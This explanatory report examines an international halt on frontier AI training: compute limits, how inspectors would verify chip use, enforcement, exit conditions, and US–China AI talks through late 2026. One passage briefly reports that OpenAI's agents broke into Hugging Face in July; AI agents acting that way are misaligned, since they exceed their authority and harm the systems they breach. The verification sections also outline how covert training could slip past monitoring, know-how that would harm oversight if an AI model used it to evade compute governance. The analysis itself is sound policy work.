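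The number comes from how long an illegal training run would take. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a training run uses half of that, 16 chips do 16 × 5 × 10¹⁴ = 8 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that rate, they would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring would begin, and about four years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴.

Lower-precision arithmetic shortens these times. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which stores each number less precisely and lets an H100 work twice as fast, so their estimates are about one week and two years. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can also use 4-bit numbers, which doubles the speed again. If developers could train a whole model well at that precision, the times for 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about four days and one year.

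Newer chips are also faster at the same precision. One B200, a Blackwell chip, is more than twice as fast as an H100. The draft allows for this by counting H100-equivalents, so about seven B200s would reach the limit. A treaty that counted chips instead would let someone keep 16 B200s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under two years even with 16-bit arithmetic.

Inspectors would struggle to enforce such a low limit. Scher and colleagues think it may be quite difficult to find groups of fewer than 100 chips. They expect foreign governments to learn about the smallest groups mostly from sales records, black markets and whistleblowers. Still, if the limit proved too loose, they would rather lower it than raise it.

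Someone could also spread one training run over many small groups of chips. A hundred groups of 16 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster, or in about ten weeks if slow connections wasted nine-tenths of their capacity. Under the draft, chips that work together over a network count as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal. But no single building would look unusual. Investigators would have to notice that someone had acquired 1,600 chips, worth about $50 million, so they would again depend on good sales records.

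### Checking what the chips compute

The surest way to stop a chip from training a model is to switch it off, and inspectors can easily confirm that a building has no power. Scher and colleagues would require chips to be switched off wherever other methods could not give enough assurance. But the parties want to keep using existing AI, so inspectors have to distinguish chips running existing models from chips training new ones.

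Scher and Thiergart's most promising method for the near future is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. In large training runs, thousands of chips must constantly share their adjustments to the model's weights, whereas a model that answers questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between them. They would need cameras and access to the cables, but not access to anyone's code. The limits would also hamper legitimate services that produce video, and they would become less effective if developers learned to train with less communication. Reinforcement learning is a particular concern because much of its computing goes into generating answers, which looks like ordinary use.

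Inspectors could also check what each chip was used for and for how long. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 of them. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the month's chip-hours. If a developer could spread the run over a whole year, they would have to account for 99.7% of the year's chip-hours.

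To check the accounts, inspectors could pick a random sample of the declared work and repeat it on other computers. If the results matched, the chips had probably done what their owner claimed. If 5% of the declarations were false, repeating 60 of them would expose at least one false declaration about 95% of the time. Sampling would be less likely to catch a single small run hidden among a year's honest work.

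### Checking without learning secrets

Repeating the work requires code and model weights, which companies guard as trade secrets and governments may one day guard like weapons designs. Nuclear inspectors dealt with a similar problem under START by counting the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design.

For AI, the equivalent of the cover would be a neutral data centre that repeated the work and reported only whether it matched the declaration. Beijing and Washington would both have to believe that the centre could not leak what it processed. Each would have good reason to doubt this if the centre used chips designed in the other's country.

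A second approach puts a small security processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could check the chip's memory against the declared work, count the chip's operations or control which other chips it communicates with, while reporting only the result. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the device would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Chips with equally strong protection built in might take three to five years. In 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress towards such mechanisms in the previous year.

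Researchers have since worked on reducing the need for trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips, even when there is no processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from the record whether the owner had followed the rules, and the record wouldn't cover chips the owner never declared.

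Until the technology improves, the main substitute is more inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as ready to use but notes that it takes a lot of labour. Posting two resident inspectors from each of the two governments at every data centre above 10 megawatts would take between 1,300 and 5,300 people. A superpower could afford that, but many of the inspectors would have to be experts whom AI companies also want to hire.

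Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest sites to open to foreigners. Scher and colleagues would use more automated monitoring and less physical access there. This might persuade generals to accept the treaty, but checks would be weakest where a government could most easily hide a project. Limiting how many chips each side may keep at these sites would partly address this, because inspectors would know the most that the chips could do even if the sites' contents stayed secret.

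### Checking that research has stopped

Inspectors can't tag and count ideas, so to enforce a ban on research they would have to watch people. MIRI's draft lets American and Chinese officials interview scientists who used to do restricted research or now work in related fields, and the scientist's own government may have someone present. Officials would also keep track of where these scientists work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website would have the scientists' whereabouts monitored as well. Democracies should be alarmed by that kind of surveillance, which a police state could easily carry out.

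Governments can also make honest work attractive. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. Paying AI researchers would cost more, especially if the offer went beyond the leading companies' staff to the about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences.

Whistleblowers may be the best source of evidence about secret projects. A large project needs engineers, electricians and managers, some of whom may fear superintelligence. The draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation, offer them asylum and protect their families. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification. Three rely on people, and the others use security features in chips and monitoring devices attached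 to the chips. The layers are largely independent, so a government would have to defeat several at once to hide a violation, but the technical ones still need significant research.

Whistleblowers would probably be less likely to expose a secret project in China than in the United States, because an American engineer could go to a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer would take a much greater risk by speaking out. Washington would therefore have to rely more on its spies, and it might demand more intrusive inspections to compensate.

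Automation weakens this kind of verification. If AI agents do most of the research, a secret project needs fewer people who could talk. Inspectors might partly make up for this by reading the agents' logs, because the agents would need chips and most chips would be in monitored sites. But inspectors would then have to check how people use AI as well as how they train it, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

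### Missiles or germs?

Supporters of a halt would most like to follow the model of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each could inspect the other for 13 years. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. They weighed and sometimes x-rayed vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but never went inside the factories. Under START, signed in 1991, the two sides exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons and the data from their missile tests, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

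The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed bad meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. His case is good evidence that whistleblowers matter but can take a very long time to appear. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. A vaccine factory and a germ weapons factory can use much the same equipment, so inspectors might have learned trade secrets without being able to prove a violation.

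*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, and that nobody has an equivalent way to tell in advance whether an AI system will do harm. This is a strong objection to limiting capability but a weaker one to limiting training compute.

Frontier AI's hardware makes it more like missiles than germs, because it requires rare machines that come from a few factories and are hard to hide in the quantities needed. But START limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers, while there are about 20 million frontier AI chips, most of them privately owned and used for legal work. Nuclear fuel is a closer comparison. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors it at more than 700 sites with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Even that system failed in Iraq in the 1980s, when the agency concentrated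 on declared sites and missed a secret weapons programme.

As in biology, a few people with ordinary equipment can do some AI research, and the same discovery may help a hospital or a secret project. Better algorithms would also reduce the equipment needed for training. If the compute needed to match Grok 4 fell a thousandfold, 16 H100s could train an equally capable model in a year.

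## How would a halt be enforced, and how would it end?

Inspectors can report an illegal training run, but a government has to stop it. MIRI's draft would give most decisions to an Executive Council that begins with only the United States and China. The Council would set policy and the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint a Director-General. Both members would have to agree on every decision.

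The Director-General would head the Coalition Technical Body, with divisions for tracking chips, checking their use, controlling research and pooling intelligence. This body could propose new compute limits, but either Council member could veto them. In an emergency, the Director-General could tighten a limit immediately, for example from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

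### Why only two countries?

Scher and colleagues keep the Council small because AI changes fast, and new rules can take effect sooner when fewer governments have to approve them. They also think power over the agreement should reflect power over AI. Other countries could join the Council later if both founders agreed, and the Council could invite some to take part in its debates but not vote. In return for their control, the Council's members would pay its regular budget.

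India is an example of what other countries would lose under this arrangement. Under MIRI's earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, India would have had a vote in a yearly conference of all members, a chance at one of ten elected council seats, and the power to block any amendment by voting against it. Under the November 2025 draft, it could only recommend amendments, and the United States and China could rewrite the treaty without its consent. An Indian company that wanted to train a model above 10²² FLOP would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. India has refused for more than fifty years to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because only five countries may keep nuclear weapons. It would probably dislike a treaty that gives special powers to two countries even more.

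Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing would not accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is outside the NPT but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

A two-member Council could also deadlock. If Washington and Beijing fell out over Taiwan or trade, the existing limits would stay in force, but neither could tighten them alone. Training methods improve every year, so fixed limits would gradually stop working.

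### Pressure on outsiders and cheats

The draft's main reward for joining is the right to own AI chips. Members could easily buy them from one another, as long as inspectors monitored the chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders. They would also need the Technical Body's permission to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. A country that stayed out could therefore lose access to many modern electronics.

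Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though members could later cut off that access and even access to chatbots. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need American and Chinese consent, because otherwise a country could join, build its own chip factories and then leave.

A member suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The Council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The two countries would therefore rely mainly on the threat to resume training to protect themselves from each other.

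Before using force, governments would normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", such as sabotaging a project with a cyberattack, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. The member would have to explain its aims publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and it could not annex territory or change the target's government. The member would not need the Council's approval first. The Council would review the action afterwards, but an American or Chinese veto could again protect the attacker.

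### An illegal data centre, from detection to response

Suppose a country outside the treaty starts building a data centre for 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips alone would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. The site would draw roughly 100 megawatts, so satellites would very probably find it during construction. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to Epoch AI figures that Finke cites, so the coalition might have three months between noticing the site and the start of training.

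In that time it could offer the country membership and access to monitored chips, intercept shipments and punish the suppliers. If most of the chips had arrived before the treaty began, export bans would come too late. Sanctions might be too slow as well. The Security Council first imposed them over Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran did not accept the main limits on the programme until 2015.

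Once training began, the site could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in three hours and match the compute behind Grok 4 in two months. The coalition might try sabotage first. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet cyberweapon to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. An ordinary data centre would be an easier target than a uranium plant inside a mountain, and attackers could perhaps disable it by cutting its power.

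Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but that promise would not bind a non-member under attack. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, but Finke's example of a treaty between China and the NATO countries would leave out Russia, which has roughly 4,000 warheads. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, and any of them might refuse to join. Scher and colleagues base the right to strike on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments would not see a training run as an armed attack.

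Scher and colleagues accept the danger because they consider an outsider's superintelligence comparable to a mass nuclear exchange. But two months into training, this site would have used only as much compute as a model that people were already using in 2025. Bombing it then would risk a war to stop something probably still harmless. If the coalition waited, the site might become dangerous without clear warning. The draft requires force to be "necessary and proportionate", and reasonable governments could disagree about when an attack met that standard.

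Going without a halt also carries a risk of war. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher argues that China would have a strong incentive to strike first if the United States neared a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent. Enforcing a halt might therefore reduce the risk of war between the superpowers, while raising the risk of war with a small country outside the treaty.

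### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved

The NPT took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty generally gets credit for keeping down the number of nuclear-armed states. Only four countries have nuclear weapons outside its rules. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. North Korea joined, announced in 1993 that it would leave, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and left in 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its weapons despite UN sanctions. Many governments still do not recognise its withdrawal. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty in the 1980s but dismantled them before joining in 1991.

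The NPT has had a handful of failures in more than half a century, which is a good record because the world can survive a few more nuclear powers. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, even one failure of a halt would be too many. NPT members promise not to help others get nuclear weapons, but MIRI's draft treaty would also require members to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

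Governments also had an easier start with nuclear weapons. The IAEA opened in 1957, so the NPT could use existing inspectors, but no similar body exists for AI. Most countries that joined the NPT had no bomb programme to give up, whereas nearly every country would like better AI for its hospitals, factories and army. Enriching uranium is still difficult after eighty years, while training a given AI model gets cheaper every year.

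The NPT allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and denies them to everyone else. MIRI's draft treaty is fairer in one respect, because it would bar every country from having superintelligence, but the two countries with the most AI chips would decide the rules.

### Six steps to a working treaty

The gradual path to a halt that Scher and colleagues sketch, as a hypothetical example, has six stages.

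| Stage | What governments do | What they need before they start |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First promises | Promise not to be first to attack critical infrastructure with AI; track their own chips; start research on verification | Enough concern in both capitals to begin |
| 2. Regular contact | Open secure channels; exchange confidential yearly reports on important AI systems and data centres; announce large training runs | Chip records that they can report, and people working on verification |
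| 3. Negotiated limits | Negotiate the treaty's limits and test inspections at data centres | Reports that have proved accurate, and channels for resolving doubts |
| 4. Treaty in force | Stop large training runs, gather chips and restrict research | Inspection methods that work, and an agreed text |
| 5. Preparation | Study alignment and plan for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power | Confidence that nobody is racing in secret |
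| 6. Careful restart | Build superintelligence with safeguards | Solutions that governments trust |

Each early step would be useful even if the next never followed. For example, each government could compare a yearly report on data centres with its satellite pictures. If the report proved false, negotiators would learn that before giving anything up.

The disadvantage is that limits on training could take years to arrive, because nobody would have to accept them until the fourth stage. The START negotiations took nine years, though with interruptions. Companies might also hurry to finish their largest runs before the limits took effect. MIRI designed its treaty for models that could not yet do much AI research themselves, so the treaty could be out of date by the end of a slow negotiation.

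### When would it be safe to resume?

A halt can end because it has succeeded or because a member leaves early. Finke examined eight past agreements on arms and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had done its job. They mostly contain rules for countries that want to leave early, so AI negotiators would have little to copy when deciding how a successful halt should end.

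Finke expects them to raise the compute limit in steps as they meet conditions. Those conditions would depend on why countries had joined.

| Aim | Possible condition for raising the limit | Who might judge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI under control | Mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour, or a full explanation of how a capable model produces its outputs | A council of safety experts | Nobody can do either for a frontier model |
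| Prevent misuse | Paid testers fail to get harmful answers from a capable model | Testers working for the treaty body | Later attackers may succeed |
| Protect jobs and social stability | Governments publish plans for job losses and other upheaval | Member governments | A plan may be worthless in practice |
| End the race between rivals | Countries create one closely monitored project to build advanced AI | Member governments | A country that must take part could block it |

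An experiment that Finke describes shows why passing a test might not be enough reason for a treaty body to raise the limit. Testers spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Governments could instead end the halt after a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to prolong it could cause an accident on purpose. Good behaviour by today's models would also be weak evidence that stronger models would behave well.

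An expert council could estimate the probability that unrestricted development would cause human extinction within, say, 25 years. Governments would still have to decide what probability they could accept, and they might reject the estimate. Nor would the estimate address the main worry of a country that feared unemployment most. Finke therefore wants governments to approve the conditions themselves.

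The next table gives Finke's grades for ways to end a halt. A condition is accurate if governments would meet it only when the danger had fallen, and verifiable if it is easy to check. The last column shows how much freedom a country keeps to change its mind. Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by freedom.

| Way out | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for ending | Medium | High | Low |
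| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI accidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| One global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and social preparation | High | Medium | Medium |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High |

Since no option does well on everything, Finke combines three. The halt would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for resuming development. The conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the halt for two years or let it end. The plan resembles the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries promised to study damage to the ozone layer and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. With AI, the limits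 would come first and the research would determine when to lift them.

A country could also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke based the notice period on how long the fastest data-centre construction takes, so that members could respond if an outsider suddenly began to catch up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

MIRI's terms are much stricter. Its treaty would have no end date, and a country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its monitored chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines. Even after it left, the remaining members could attack any illegal project on its territory. It is hard to imagine an American president surrendering most of the world's AI computing power to leave a treaty. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures,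 such as giving American and Chinese officials kill switches for each other's data centres.

Deadlock would end the halt under Finke's proposal but keep the limit from rising under MIRI's. Under Finke's, the government most eager to resume could refuse every proposed condition and extension until the halt ended. Under MIRI's, the more cautious of the two Council members could veto every increase in the limit. Negotiators would probably fight harder over what happens in a deadlock than over whether the period should be five years or six.

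### What happened to START

START took effect in 1994 for 15 years and limited the United States and Russia to 6,000 nuclear warheads each. The parties could extend it for five years at a time, and either could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, though neither did. In 2002, the two countries agreed to lower limits in the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which had no inspections of its own and so depended on START's.

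START expired in December 2009, 14 months before its successor, New START, took effect. During that time the United States and Russia had no treaty inspections of each other's strategic weapons, though neither seems to have exploited the gap. New START then limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021.

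New START had begun to fail by then. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation without withdrawing from the treaty. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped sending the required data, although both sides said they were still respecting the limits.

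The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, refused. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have started "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but they did not replace the limits.

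Suspending an AI treaty, as Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, would do more damage to a halt than Russia's suspension did to nuclear arms control. American satellites could still see Russian missile silos, and Russia could not have built a new arsenal in a few weeks. If China or the United States stopped admitting AI inspectors, satellites would still show the data centres, but nobody outside could be sure whether the chips inside were running old models or training new ones.

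China's part in New START's end also shows that a deal between two powers can become unacceptable to one of them when a third grows strong enough. If India or a group of Gulf states built up a large stock of chips outside the AI halt, the United States or China might demand a new treaty and let the old one lapse. Finke's five-year term would also leave less time to agree on what comes next than it took to negotiate the original START.

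### The danger of a sudden restart

When a halt ended, AI developers could resume training much faster than nuclear powers could expand their arsenals after New START expired. Computing power equal to a million H100 chips, about a twentieth of today's world total, could repeat Grok 4's training in about six days. If factories kept making chips during a halt, developers would restart with far more computing power than they had when they stopped.

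In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how growing computing power could break an agreement between two countries. Each country needs time to respond if the other secretly resumes training. As chips accumulate, a country that cheats can advance faster, which leaves the other less time to respond, so both have to spend more on monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

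In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months and the weaker country starts six months behind. At first, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, but after two years it would need less than six. Cooperation remains worthwhile for about 19 months. That period grows to nearly 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, or to about 25 months if the two sides do joint safety research that each can check. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start.

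The numbers are illustrative assumptions, so month 19 is not a reliable basis for planning a treaty. They are still discouraging for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal in *AI 2040* that the two countries pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's model, a five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring, a slower build-up of chips, or both. MIRI's draft would let the Council limit yearly chip production, which would directly slow that build-up.

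The leap after a halt could be very large. In Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, progress from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts takes 18 months at full speed. Computing power again doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. If a halt began at the start of that period and developers then resumed at full speed, the same formulas give these results:

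- after a one-year halt, the 18 months of progress would take about 11 months
- after two years, it would take about six and a half months
- after five years, it would take about one month.

Society might then face in a month what it would otherwise have faced over a year and a half, though it would have had five more years of safety research. The calculation does not account for better training methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that limits on compute alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of such methods. If hidden or permitted research cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, each chip could do the work of 243 after five years. This is another reason MIRI wants to restrict research.

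Developers could restart gradually. In Gan's model, a laboratory that begins a year late could follow the original path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use many of the rest for safety research. Governments could enforce something similar by raising the limit in steps. If they started at 10²⁴ FLOP and raised it tenfold every year, the limit would reach the size of Grok 4's training run in about 2.7 years. But inspectors would have to keep working while the limit rose, so a gradual restart would be impossible if the treaty collapsed.

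A known end date makes the jump more likely. Finke warns that developers who expect no extension would spend the last years of the halt preparing for a rush. A halt that ended only when governments met a condition would make such preparations riskier, but it might never end.

### The danger of a halt that never ends

Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the halt in place until alignment research has a long record of success, researchers agree that its methods work, there are strong controls on misuse, and there is a cautious global project to build the next systems. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or concentrated power. Each condition is reasonable, but together they would give opponents of AI many chances to object to ending the halt. Companies that profited from existing models might also prefer that it continue, to keep new competitors out.

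The halt would make evidence for the safety methods harder to get, because nobody could build more powerful systems to test them on. A sceptic could always say that the methods might fail on such systems.

Some people would consider a permanent halt a success, but others would object that patients would die waiting for medicines that better AI might have discovered. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. On that view, a considerable risk of catastrophe can be worth taking, and a short pause late in development is better than a long one now. This conclusion depends heavily on counting only existing people, and anyone who also cares about the generations that extinction would prevent has much more reason to wait.

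A very long halt might not remain safe, because better methods and hidden chips would gradually make a secret project easier. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day have to weigh that danger against the danger of building superintelligence themselves. If they no longer trusted the halt to hold, they could end it before anyone had solved alignment.

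## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

Most plans for a halt depend on the United States and China agreeing first. By early December 2026 the two governments had announced that they would hold regular talks about AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. American officials also describe an understanding that people should stay involved in military decisions. None of this limits which models a company may train.

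### The record before 2026

In November 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, in Switzerland. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never made such a statement, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

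That promise came with no inspections and did not require either country to give up a weapon. But Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* reports that both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting, so each knew that the other had publicly endorsed it.

### Beijing in May

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), includes 200 Boeing aircraft and renewed access for more than 400 beef plants, but not AI. Perhaps the administration did not want to publicize AI safety talks with a competitor.

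Anthropic's Mythos, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed members of Congress in April, gave both sides a reason to talk. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Chinese officials first suspected the claims about Mythos were American hype or a pretext for denying China access. They later worried that American firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks remained vulnerable.

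That fear gives Beijing a reason to want both rules on cyberattacks and a way to communicate in a crisis, though not necessarily a halt. Lee expects Beijing to write rules for AI agents while speeding up their development.

### Washington in September

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, the two sides held the promised dialogue during their eighth round of economic and trade talks. On 21 September, just after meeting his Chinese counterpart in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism between the two countries", which at that point was only an American proposal.

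Putting AI in the trade talks gives it a regular place on the agenda and the attention of senior officials. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the talks on safety.

Xi's state visit later that week produced two results. The governments set up a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The name is misleading, because the Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both results, and said of the new term only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

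The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Those details will determine how useful the channel is. If it had existed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, rules covering any loss of control would have required Washington to tell Beijing about a security failure at a leading American company, while rules covering only attacks on the other country would have let it keep quiet.

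Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it (*Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, 2026). One discouraging precedent is from February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

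### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

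China's official account is more cautious. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua attributes this call to Xi alone, though it also reports that the two sides agreed to write an action plan for the wider relationship. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that day, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war, but not AI.

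Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen, telling CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that chose its own targets in a war already under way would break the first rule but probably not the second.

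Neither version appeared in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi may well have agreed in private, since he had accepted a similar rule for nuclear weapons two years earlier. But until Beijing confirms that he did, the claim is weaker evidence of a commitment than the 2024 promise.

Both armed forces also have reasons to give AI more autonomy. The Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves a hundred recommendations an hour is technically involved in each decision but has little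 time to assess it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Satellites cannot show whether a person or a program chose a target.

The table places each step on the scale of requests from the beginning of the report.

| Step | What it commits the governments to do | Type of agreement |
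|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons | Safety standard, with no checks |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Begin talks | Dialogue |
| Notification mechanism, 21 September | Nothing, since it was a US proposal | Hotline, proposed |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue, September | Exchange views | Dialogue |
| Incident channel, September | Set up a channel, with no date or rules announced | Hotline |
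| "Joint guardrails", November | Nothing specific | Possibly a safety standard |
| Military decisions, November | Keep humans involved, by Bessent's account | Safety standard, unwritten |

The two governments have not agreed to slow AI development. They have agreed, at least on paper, to most of the dialogue and crisis channel that House Democrats requested in their September letter. There is no sign that Trump raised the mutual pause that a group of senators asked him to consider.

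### What does Trump want?

Trump accepted the idea of guardrails but still wanted to win the race. On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, he said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead. On the morning of Xi's visit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department.

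In Shenzhen he told other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". According to VOA, he also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bloomberg quoted him as saying "robust" instead of "globalist". Only VOA's wording would leave room for him to accept strict American laws, but either would rule out MIRI's treaty.

A day later he announced the joint guardrails and repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". According to Frudd, he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if those regulations destroyed trillions of dollars of value. A halt would almost certainly do so, since investors value AI companies largely for the models they expect the companies to build.

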